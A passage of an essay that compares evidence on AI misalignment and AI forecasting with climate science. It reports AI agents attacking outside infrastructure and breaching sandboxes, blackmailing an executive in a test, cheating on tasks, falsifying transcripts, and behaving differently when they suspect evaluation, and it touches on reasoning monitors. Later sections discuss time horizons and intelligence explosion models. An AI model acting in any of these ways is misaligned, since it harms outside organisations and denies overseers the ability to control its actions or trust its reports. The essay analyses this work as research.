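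OpenAI had not switched on the monitors that read agents' written reasoning, and it estimates that they would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. One of its teams had noticed some of the unauthorised communication in late May. When OpenAI later repeated the tests with the instructions and controls it uses in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold.

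Still, reward hacking doesn't explain everything the agents did. Küsters stresses in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the culprit was a collective, not a single rogue agent. METR found that some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would benefit the group, which a pure score-maximiser would be unlikely to do. OpenAI suspects that they were generalising from training in which it had wanted agents to cooperate. Other agents read the messages and refused to join in, and one wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical."

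The two readings conflict less than they seem to. Reward hacking is a form of misalignment, because the system pursues a score instead of what its developers wanted. Poor supervision doesn't explain why the agents tried, only why nobody stopped them. But the International AI Safety Report reserves "loss of control" for cases with no clear way to regain it. By that definition OpenAI did not lose control, because, as Fortune (2026) pointed out, it could still identify the model and cut off its access.

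Hugging Face reported the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible, which makes it unlikely that the affair was a marketing stunt, as some people on social media claimed it was. METR's investigators took no payment, though they accepted free use of OpenAI's models. They spent only six days at the company, OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report, and they had to leave much of the reading to AI systems that they call "often-unreliable". They also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts they examined, a kind of error that climate scientists don't face with thermometers, even badly placed ones.

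### How often it happens

Other tests also affected real people that summer. In 9 of 43 runs of the UK AISI cybersecurity test that Hinton cited, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the task that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated it in a simulation. The model often wrote that its targets were probably simulated, and gave bad reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when the researchers simply asked, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even if the model appears to think it is in a simulation. Their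 advice is a fair answer to the comparison with actors, and comes from the institute that published that comparison. Järviniemi had also co-written one of the papers that Summerfield and colleagues criticised.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four more cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, which was false because of a mistake in the set-up. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents, then in August found the fourth in transcripts that the first search had missed. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to cybersecurity, and found the same four incidents but nothing else as serious.

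The measured rate of this behaviour depends on which cases are counted. Nine runs in 43 is 21 percent, three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000, and four in 481 million is one in 120 million. Each figure is correct, but they differ by a factor of tens of millions because the first comes from one troublesome test and the last from nearly everything that Anthropic could search. There is no agreement on what a misalignment rate should cover, as there is for global average temperature, which covers the whole surface of the Earth.

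All these incidents happened in cybersecurity tests, with some of the usual safeguards turned off and a model assigned to break into systems. The agents did attack systems belonging to people outside the laboratory, but the test conditions made such attacks more likely. Temperature readings from weather stations in hot cities are similar. They are real, but they come from places where high readings are expected. Muller addressed this problem in the climate record by adding thousands of stations elsewhere. For AI, the equivalent would be records of ordinary work in offices and homes, which outsiders mostly can't see.

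### Falling rates and suspicious models

Measured misbehaviour does not rise steadily the way temperature does. In November 2026 Anthropic reported how often models used files or credentials from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computer meant to contain a model's actions. Mythos 5 did so in 39 percent of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3 percent and the new Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low, and the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed that misalignment risk was still low.

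This is encouraging because it suggests that developers can train some bad behaviour away, whereas nobody can stop carbon dioxide from absorbing heat. But the number of incidents can grow even as the rate falls. If the rate drops to a twelfth of what it was while companies run a hundred times as many agents, there will be about eight times as many incidents, and more capable agents can do more damage in each. OpenAI also found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication both became more common over the course of a single training run.

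A bigger problem is that models increasingly recognise when they may be undergoing a test. This evaluation awareness can change the behaviour the test is meant to measure. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes models that adjust their answers to look less capable or better behaved than they are.

Anthropic's blackmail study contains an early example. The researchers told Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test or in real use. Over 500 runs, it blackmailed the executive in 55 percent of the 107 where it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5 percent of the 324 where it wrote that it was in a test. Even if it had blackmailed him in all 69 runs where it didn't commit to either view, the overall rate would have been 30 percent, compared with at least 86 percent without the instruction. Telling the model to consider whether it was in a test changed the result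 more than directly ordering it not to blackmail had.

Newer models don't need the hint to suspect a test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases, an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) cites Anthropic's figures, which show that awareness of a test shaped a real choice in 43 percent of the audited transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic doesn't estimate how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

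Some arithmetic shows why that matters. Suppose a model suspects a test in a share s of runs and misbehaves at rate a when it does and at rate b when it doesn't. The measured rate is then

m = s × a + (1 − s) × b

Setting s to 96 percent and m to 3.1 percent gives only an illustration, because the figures come from two different tests, and considering that something might be a test is weaker than believing it is one. If the model behaved perfectly whenever it suspected a test, its rate of misbehavior in the other 4 percent of runs would be 0.031/0.04, or about 78 percent. If its suspicions had no effect on its behavior, the rate in those runs would be 3.1 percent. The overall rate is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell which is true.

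An amateur experiment posted on the forum LessWrong gives some idea of the size of the effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with stricter safeguards.

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
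|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Without the line telling the models about the test, the newer model cheated 23 percentage points less often than the older one. With it, the difference was 46 points, so half of the apparent improvement came from the line. The experiment took a couple of days and covered one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. But the design is what cheema is asking for, and a company could repeat it on hundreds of tasks.

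A model's awareness that it may be in a test can make it look either safer or more dangerous. Mythos 5 apparently went ahead with some of its attacks because it took the targets for simulations, in which case the awareness made it look worse. Climate scientists could correct their satellite record because they could calculate the size of the error, but AI researchers don't yet know even whether their results overstate or understate the danger. Many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are also weakening, some of them faster than UK AISI had expected, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026).

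### What would close the gap

The evidence is good enough to show that misalignment happens. Models from several companies have pursued goals their developers did not intend, outside researchers have confirmed it, and real organisations have suffered the consequences. Someone who still calls misalignment science fiction is ignoring published observations. A fair comparison is with what physicists knew by the 1950s, when they had a real mechanism but no warming trend they could confidently attribute to it.

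For misalignment to lead to catastrophe, an AI system would have to keep pursuing its aims beyond a single task, become able to resist correction, and remain misaligned despite its developers' efforts. The July agents did not meet all these conditions. Their attack wound down as their runs ended, and OpenAI then restricted access to the model. Fortune's article describes a model that nobody could find or switch off as a different and harder problem, and nobody has reported such a model. People also dispute whether AI systems will ever be capable enough to cause a catastrophe, which experiments on blackmail cannot resolve.

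The most useful observations would track several generations of models. Before each model is finished, researchers would publish a forecast of how often it will act against its developers' wishes and how hard it will try to avoid correction. Outsiders would then measure both during ordinary work, where the model has no test to detect, using the same definitions every time. If serious misbehaviour rose with ability despite companies' best efforts to train it away, people who warn about AI would have evidence worth comparing with the temperature record. If it fell towards zero under the same conditions, sceptics would have the better evidence. Either way, conclusions about systems that people could no longer switch off would still be extrapolations, but they would be based on a measured trend.

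Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts suggests that measurement on this scale is feasible. But the company searched its own records, used its own model to review those it flagged, and was looking for attacks that had already happened. For the series to persuade anyone outside the companies, somebody else would have to take the measurements.

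## AI forecasting models and climate models

Outsiders can already follow one measured trend in AI, the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. Forecasters extend this trend years ahead, much as climate scientists project temperatures, and many warnings about the next few years rely on these forecasts. Scientists judge forecasting models largely by validation, checking a model's output against observations that weren't used to build it. Climate scientists have published checkable projections since about 1970, while the best-known AI forecasting models date from 2025.

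### From carbon dioxide to degrees

The simplest climate model is a single formula. Every doubling of carbon dioxide adds about the same amount of heating, so the eventual warming is

T = S × log₂(C/C₀)

where S is climate sensitivity, C₀ is the starting concentration and C is the new one. The logarithm counts the doublings. Going from 280 parts per million to about 425, roughly today's level, is 0.6 of a doubling. A sensitivity of 2.5 degrees therefore gives 1.5 degrees of eventual warming, a sensitivity of 3 gives 1.8, and a sensitivity of 4 gives 2.4. The highest answer is 1.6 times the lowest.

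Temperatures measured today would not exactly match these numbers, because the ocean takes centuries to warm fully, methane and other gases add to the warming, and haze from burning fuel offsets some of it.

Full climate models calculate climate sensitivity instead of assuming it. They divide the air and the ocean into boxes, often about 100 kilometres across, and calculate how heat, moisture and wind move between them. Clouds are much smaller than the boxes, so modellers use approximate rules for them, and different rules produce different sensitivities. Several of the models prepared for the IPCC's 2021 report gave a sensitivity of more than 5 degrees. The IPCC gave these models less weight, partly because they simulated faster warming over recent decades than was observed. Models are also less reliable on regional detail. In parts of West Africa, some project an increase in rainfall and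 others a decrease.

The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather and three colleagues published the best-known check of past climate projections in 2020. They compared 17 projections of global temperature, made between 1970 and 2007, with the temperatures recorded afterwards, up to 2017. Ten matched within the margin of error. A projection can miss because its physics is wrong or because its author misjudged how much people would emit, so the team also compared how much warming each model produced for a given amount of extra heating. On that test, 14 of the 17 matched. The most famous miss was the middle scenario published in 1988 by James Hansen of NASA, which warmed about 50 percent too fast. He had expected more methane and other greenhouse gases than people went on to emit. Given the heating that actually occurred, his model did well, as did most of the private projections by Exxon's scientists.

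### How METR measures a task

METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and measures each task's length by averaging the times of those who succeed. Each AI model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to show how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. METR then plots the horizons against the models' release dates.

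A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, though it is often misread as how long the model works. Models usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring.

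In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 131 days since 2023. The growth rate is more robust than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

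Progress may also be uneven even if time horizons double steadily. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that for AI models, tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 are almost equally hard. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Physicists can explain why warming depends on the logarithm of carbon dioxide concentration, but nobody has a comparable explanation of why time horizons should double at regular intervals. The trend could therefore change without contradicting any theory.

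By 2026 METR's test was nearly too easy to measure the best models. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and METR considers measurements above that length unreliable. Cheating also made measurement harder. METR calculated three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but endorsed none of them: about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left out the runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success.

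In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that gains have continued on tasks that software can check, but that models remain weaker where success takes judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. An AI system would need to be good at this sort of work to run its own research.

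### Eight hours or 38

When METR published its trend in March 2025, the best public model had a horizon of about one hour. By December 2026, 21 months later, the horizon would be 8 hours if it doubled every seven months (three doublings) and 38 hours if it doubled every four (five and a quarter).

| Projection | Low | High | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eventual warming at 425 parts per million | 1.5°C | 2.4°C | 1.6 |
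| Eventual warming at 560 parts per million | 2.5°C | 4°C | 1.6 |
| Horizon after 21 months | 8 hours | 38 hours | 4.8 |
| Horizon after 42 months | 64 hours | 1,448 hours | 23 |

The AI spread is three times as wide as the climate spread after 21 months, and it keeps growing. The uncertain number in the warming formula is a multiplier, so the ratio of the high estimate to the low one stays at 1.6 however much carbon dioxide people emit. In the horizon calculation, the uncertain number is in the exponent, so a small disagreement about the doubling time leads to a very large disagreement about the horizon within a few years.

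The comparison makes climate science look slightly better than it is, because the warming formula takes the concentration as given, while anyone projecting temperatures for 2100 also has to guess future emissions. A fairer comparison would use an AI formula that takes computing power as given and predicts ability from it. Forecasters have built models like this, but they have to estimate the relationship between computing power and ability from past trends.

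The estimated time horizon grew faster than either trend predicted. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The seven-month doubling trend implied about 3 hours for that month, and the four-month trend about 7. The margin of error ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the four-month trend may have been right. METR's original seven-month trend looks too slow, but its prediction of continued exponential growth has held up.

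### AI 2027 and its critics

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario, in April 2025. Its lead author was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. In the story, an AI system matches the best human programmers in early 2027 and helps to build its successors, and superintelligence arrives within about a year. The AI kills nearly everyone in one ending, and people slow down and keep control in the other. Eli Lifland, another author, explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as such a detailed story can be. Its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing, but faster than the team's medians by publication.

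Two models support the story. The timelines model extends METR's trend until the time horizon is long enough for a superhuman coder. In some runs the doubling time stays constant, and in others each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The takeoff model starts from the superhuman coder, estimates how long each further step would take human researchers alone, and divides that time by how much AI speeds up the work. A step that would take people four years takes about ten months at five times the speed and about two months at 25 times. The authors supplied the steps and the multipliers largely from their own judgement.

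In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a long critique of the timelines model. One target was the shrinking doubling times, and a little arithmetic shows why. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10 percent less, all the doublings together take

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5/(1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The horizon becomes infinite after 45 months whether it starts at one second or one hour. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve and very little on data about what AI systems can do now. titotal also found that the curve fitted METR's past data poorly, and that a graph the forecasters had shared did not come from their model.

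The AI 2027 timelines model's authors had a reason for its shape. A person who can manage a one-year project can probably manage a two-year one, so later doublings in project length may need less new skill than earlier ones. This is plausible, but it doesn't establish when the doublings should start to take less time, or how much less. The authors conceded the error in the graph. In AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, Lifland argues that people cannot avoid acting on some view of when AGI will come. Someone deciding whether to go to law school has to guess whether AGI will arrive before the degree pays off, and it is better to guess explicitly. This is a good reason to make an estimate, but a much weaker reason to trust one from a model whose shape its authors chose, since the student could get an equally explicit number by asking a few sensible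 people.

The AI 2027 forecasters checked their own predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and the group later raised this estimate to 75 percent. In December 2025, the group published a replacement model that put full automation of coding about three years later than the original model had.

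### A model surprised by its own subject

Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder then moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that relying on time horizons had "huge weaknesses", among them that nobody knows what horizon, if any, corresponds to full automation. They added two other starting points: how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies and how much revenue those companies earn.

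Less than three months later, METR reported on Anthropic after its staff had spent eleven weeks there, interviewed about fifteen people and studied internal data. They concluded that, at least on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main measurement as 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every company's models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

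In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November 2026 at less than 4 percent. They now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define a superhuman AI researcher as a system so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50 percent chance of such a system arriving before 2029.

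| How they made the forecast | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on automation | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up gained per benchmark point | July or December 2027 |
| Keeping only the runs of their own model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

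The agreement is less impressive than it looks because the methods share much of their evidence. Most rely on Anthropic's data or on METR's interpretation of it, so an error there would change the results in several rows at once. In climate science, the agreement is between much more independent sources, such as ocean floats and measurements of the stratosphere.

The last row deserves particular caution. Climate scientists also favour model runs that match past temperatures, which is how the IPCC dealt with models that projected too much warming. But the forecasters kept a few percent of the runs from a model that had just failed a test, and those runs might have matched by luck while getting the causes wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason their model had been wrong and reached no strong conclusion.

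Outsiders also can't repeat METR's analysis. Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic sensibly wanted to keep competitors from using this evidence. Muller could settle his doubts about the temperature record by rebuilding it from the station data, but a sceptic of the Anthropic figure can't check it that way.

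### Research that speeds itself up

In a September 2026 paper, Chan and colleagues propose a mechanism for the acceleration. AI systems add to the research workforce, the larger workforce produces better AI systems, and those systems enlarge the workforce again. OpenAI can generate around 10 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) a day, and an AI system uses roughly 500,000 tokens to do a day of a researcher's work. At that rate, OpenAI's systems could do the work of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues say this estimate could be ten times too high or too low.

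Better software doesn't guarantee acceleration, because new ideas also get harder to find. Let A be the quality of AI software. Once AI does all the research, the amount of research labour grows in proportion to A, and a standard model from economics gives

dA/dt = c × A^(1 + λ − β)

Here c is a constant, λ measures how much extra researchers help, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Progress speeds up if r = λ/β is greater than 1 and slows down if it is less. Historical data from three areas of AI research give central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaging them gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of A takes 76 percent as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and AI progress ends up more than ten times as fast as today.

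Climate feedbacks have a similar threshold. Doubling carbon dioxide causes about 1.2 degrees of warming on its own. Feedbacks such as extra water vapour add a fraction f of that warming, then f of the added amount, and so on. The total is 1.2/(1 − f), so sensitivities of 2.5 to 4 degrees correspond to f between about 0.5 and 0.7. At f = 1 the warming would run away. Climate scientists disagree about how far f is below 1, whereas AI researchers do not know whether r is above or below 1, since the 90 percent ranges for two of the three areas include values well below 1. If r were 0.73, near the low end of one range, and β were unchanged, the same nine doublings would take about eight years and progress would slow to less than a fifth of its starting pace.

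The estimate of λ, 1.40, is also suspicious. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would multiply their output by 2.6, whereas economists usually assume that output would less than double because people duplicate one another's work. Chan and colleagues acknowledge a likely reason for the high estimate, which is that computing power grew over the same years, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from better hardware. This doesn't show that r is below 1, because a lower λ might come with a lower β, but it makes the 17-month figure hard to rely on.

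Several bottlenecks could also stop the loop:

| Bottleneck | How it could stop the acceleration | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns | Each advance takes more work than the last | Central estimates favour acceleration, but are very uncertain |
| Computing power | Better models may need ever larger experiments | Mixed; if experiments must grow in step with training runs, no explosion is possible |
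| Data | Internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to sustain even today's pace | Models can train on their own attempts in mathematics and code, less clearly elsewhere |
| Tasks that resist automation | The remaining human work sets the pace | Mostly theoretical |
| Slow processes | Training a leading model can take three months or more | No direct evidence |

The fourth row is easy to quantify. If people still do a fifth of the work at their old speed, even infinitely fast AI makes the whole job at most five times faster. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that its AI agents' sessions spend around 80 percent of the time waiting for human input. People therefore slow the work at present, which gives companies a strong incentive to remove them from it.

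Slow processes may be the most serious obstacle. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that growth can accelerate towards infinity only if the time each loop takes shrinks rapidly towards zero. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, the ninth doubling takes about 15 days, far less than a training run takes now. Companies can improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch, but nobody knows how much they can improve it this way. Ord points out that growth could still be dangerously fast without approaching infinity.

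Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR's report to mean that no bottleneck has appeared so far. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, or the loop.) But rapid progress isn't enough to establish that the loop is amplifying itself. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, uses his own model to show that more money and computing power can produce rapid progress even while each gain fades from one generation to the next. A loop that has begun to amplify itself may also look ordinary at first. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to measure how much a better model speeds up work on the next one, and how much harder that work has become.

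### Early, late or not at all

AI forecasters have erred in both directions. Early researchers were far too optimistic, while respondents to the 2016 survey by Katja Grace's team were often too cautious. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) looked back on arguments that AI might reach a time horizon of eight hours by August 2025, when the longest was actually closer to two. In January 2026, Cotra guessed that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she considered that guess much too low.

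| Who and when | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon, AI pioneer, 1957 | A computer is world chess champion within 10 years | 30 years late |
| Simon, 1965 | Machines can do any human work within 20 years | Not so far |
| Hinton, 2016 | AI reads scans better than radiologists in 5 years, perhaps 10 | Late; he has conceded that his timing was wrong |
| Surveyed researchers, 2016 | AI writes a good high-school essay by 2026 | About three years early |
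| Surveyed researchers, 2016 | AI matches the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest by about 2050 | About 25 years early |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Happened in July 2025 |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | 85% on a test of fixing real software by mid-2025 | Late; the best score was 74.5% |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | OpenAI's annual revenue reaches $18 billion | About $20 billion |
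| Cotra, January 2026 | A 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026 | About 12 hours by February |

The superforecasters in the table took part in the tournament that produced the 0.38 percent estimate of extinction. The AI experts there did only somewhat better on the Olympiad question, giving that outcome a probability of 8.6 percent. Between 2022 and 2023, surveyed researchers' combined forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved thirteen years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. Climate scientists' range for climate sensitivity changed much less over four decades.

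Forecasts of AI progress have erred in both directions, so assuming that AI always arrives sooner than people think would not correct them. Surveyed researchers underestimated progress in writing and mathematics. *AI 2027* overestimated scores on software tests in 2025, and its authors' next model underestimated the acceleration of 2026. Kokotajlo has a better claim to foresight than most. In 2021 he wrote a scenario of the following five years that Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes as a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history. However, this is only one scenario, and Scott Alexander, who writes that blog, helped write *AI 2027*.

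### Forecasts of catastrophe

All the successes in the table concern what AI systems can do or how much money they make, not whether they will take control from people or kill them. *AI 2027* can be right about OpenAI's revenue, but that doesn't show which of its two endings is more likely. The ending depends on the AI system's aims and on how people respond, and no forecaster has a tested model of either.

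Forecasters' short-term successes also don't make their risk estimates more credible. When the Forecasting Research Institute scored the tournament's near-term questions, it found no clear relationship between participants' accuracy and how much risk they predicted.

The harm from warming is also harder to project than temperature. In 2024 *Nature* published a widely cited estimate of the economic damage from warming. Other economists found that faulty data from Uzbekistan had inflated the estimate. Leaving that country out cut the projected loss of world income in 2100 from 62 percent to 23 percent, and in December 2025 the authors retracted the paper. Economists can at least study how past heatwaves affected harvests and wages. But the successes that Hausfather's team found were in modelling the physics, so citing them to support a claim about economic collapse is the same mistake as citing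 METR's trend to support a claim about extinction.

### A test that an AI model could pass

In an AI version of Hausfather's test, a forecaster would publish a model and its code, then leave both unchanged. The model would predict AI ability from inputs such as computing power, the number of researchers and how much of the research AI does. A year later, someone else would enter the actual inputs and compare the result with new measurements. If the forecast failed with the guessed inputs but succeeded with the actual ones, as Hansen's did, the forecaster would have misjudged the inputs and not how AI improves. The model should also have to predict better than a simple extension of METR's trend to justify its added complexity.

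Researchers could test the idea of an intelligence explosion more sharply once AI does nearly all the research. If r has the value that Chan and colleagues use, successive doublings of software quality should take about 4.5, 3.4 and 2.6 months, a total of 10.5 months. If r is 0.73, they should take about 4.5, 5.4 and 6.6 months, a total of 16.5. Researchers would have to correct for growth in computing power, but they could tell the two predictions apart within a year or so. Climate scientists often need decades for such a check because temperature is so noisy.

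The main obstacles are practical. The test needs tasks long enough that the best AI models still fail some of them, including tasks that call for judgement, and scoring that the models can't cheat. It also needs AI companies' figures on computing power and automation in a form outsiders can inspect, and several rounds, because a forecaster can be right once by luck. Passing would be a good reason to take a forecasting model seriously on how fast AI will improve, but not yet on catastrophe.

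## Who pays the experts and what that proves

Outsiders who can't repeat METR's analysis of Anthropic or see the reasoning behind a p(doom) have to decide how much to trust the people who produced them, and many start by asking who pays them. Climate sceptics have long asked this about climate scientists, and environmentalists ask it about the sceptics. People on every side of the AI debate now ask it about each other.

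### What a payment can explain away

A debunking argument holds that a belief is unreliable because its cause has nothing to do with its truth. When the supposed cause is money, the argument runs:

1. Experts say a danger is real because someone pays them to.
2. The money would have led them to say so whether or not the danger was real.
3. Therefore their saying so is no evidence that it is real.

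Even if somebody pays the experts and the payer decides what they find, the danger may still exist. The argument only puts listeners back where they were before the experts spoke. Its second premise is also usually false. Somebody pays nearly every expert, but the payer seldom decides what the expert will find. A hospital pays its radiologists, for example, but their reports still depend on the scans.

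Money can also weaken testimony without making it worthless. Suppose an honest expert would warn of a danger 90 percent of the time if it were real and 10 percent of the time if it weren't. That expert's warning multiplies the odds of the danger being real by nine. Now suppose a share m of experts would give the warning regardless, because of who pays them. A warning from an expert picked at random then multiplies the odds by

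(m + 0.9(1 − m)) / (m + 0.1(1 − m))

A warning from one of these experts multiplies the odds by 4.8 if one expert in ten is for sale, by 1.7 if half are, and by 1 if all are. The debunking argument succeeds completely only in the last case. As long as some experts are honest, reassurance divides the odds by nine whatever share is for sale, because only the honest ones give it.

Funding biases data much less easily than it biases expert opinion. A company can pay for a misleading summary of temperature readings, or decline to pay for any readings, but someone with a different funder can take new ones. A debunking argument about funding therefore most weakens claims that rest on an expert's word.

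### Do climate scientists follow the grants?

Haugen (2024), in a guest post on the climatologist Judith Curry's website, says the climate movement "is backed by powerful political and financial interests". In the mid-2010s the US government spent about $2.5 billion a year on research into climate and other global changes, more than half of it through NASA, which flies the satellites. Climate scientists need to win grants to build a career.

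But research funding doesn't explain why climate scientists concluded that humans are causing warming. Tyndall and Arrhenius did their work long before anyone gave grants for climate research. Agencies also pay for research into open questions, so a scientist who cared only about money would do better to say that the cause of warming was still unknown. Governments that wanted a different answer have not been able to buy one. Under George W. Bush, a White House official who had worked for the American Petroleum Institute edited scientists' reports to make the science sound less certain, which he would not have needed to do if the scientists had been writing what their funders wanted.

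Muller's temperature study came close to an experiment on whether funding sways results. His team took $150,000 from a foundation set up by Charles Koch, whose company refines oil, and still found the same warming as other researchers.

Haugen's accusation is more plausible for research on the damage from warming. A team seeking money to study drought has a reason to stress how bad droughts will be, and estimates of damage leave more room for judgement than measurements of the stratosphere.

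### Exxon's money and Exxon's scientists

Environmentalists make the same argument about climate sceptics. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, ExxonMobil gave nearly $16 million to 43 advocacy organisations between 1998 and 2005, many of which disputed climate science. Willie Soon, a researcher at the Harvard-Smithsonian Center for Astrophysics who attributed much of the recent warming to the Sun, took more than $1.2 million from fossil fuel interests and failed to disclose it in at least eleven papers.

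That is a good reason not to take Soon's word for anything, but the evidence that proves him wrong is the satellite measurements of the Sun, and it would do so whether or not he was paid.

Critics of fossil fuel money sometimes inflate the sums. The sociologist Robert Brulle found that 91 organisations opposed to climate action had a combined income of about $900 million a year. Some newspapers reported that as the amount spent on fighting climate policy, but the income funded all the organisations' work, and many of them worked mostly on other issues.

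Exxon is a more damaging case because its own scientists had already predicted global warming. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compared the temperature projections that the company's scientists reported between 1977 and 2003 with later observations. Depending on the test, 63 to 83 percent of the projections proved accurate. On average they predicted about 0.2 degrees of warming per decade, and they were at least as skilful as Hansen's. The scientists also rejected the idea of a coming ice age and expected human-caused warming to become detectable around 2000.

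In an earlier study, Supran and Oreskes found that about four fifths of Exxon's internal documents and research papers accepted human-caused warming. Only 12 percent of the opinion-style advertisements the company placed in the *New York Times* did so, and about four fifths expressed doubt. ExxonMobil objected that many of the advertisements came from Mobil before the two companies merged in 1999, and it denies having misled anyone.

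The second premise of the debunking argument is false of Exxon's scientists, who got the right answer even though an oil company paid them. It is probably true of Exxon's advertisements, which would have cast doubt on warming whatever the scientists had found. A reader who knew only that Exxon paid for both couldn't have told which to believe.

### The donors behind AI safety

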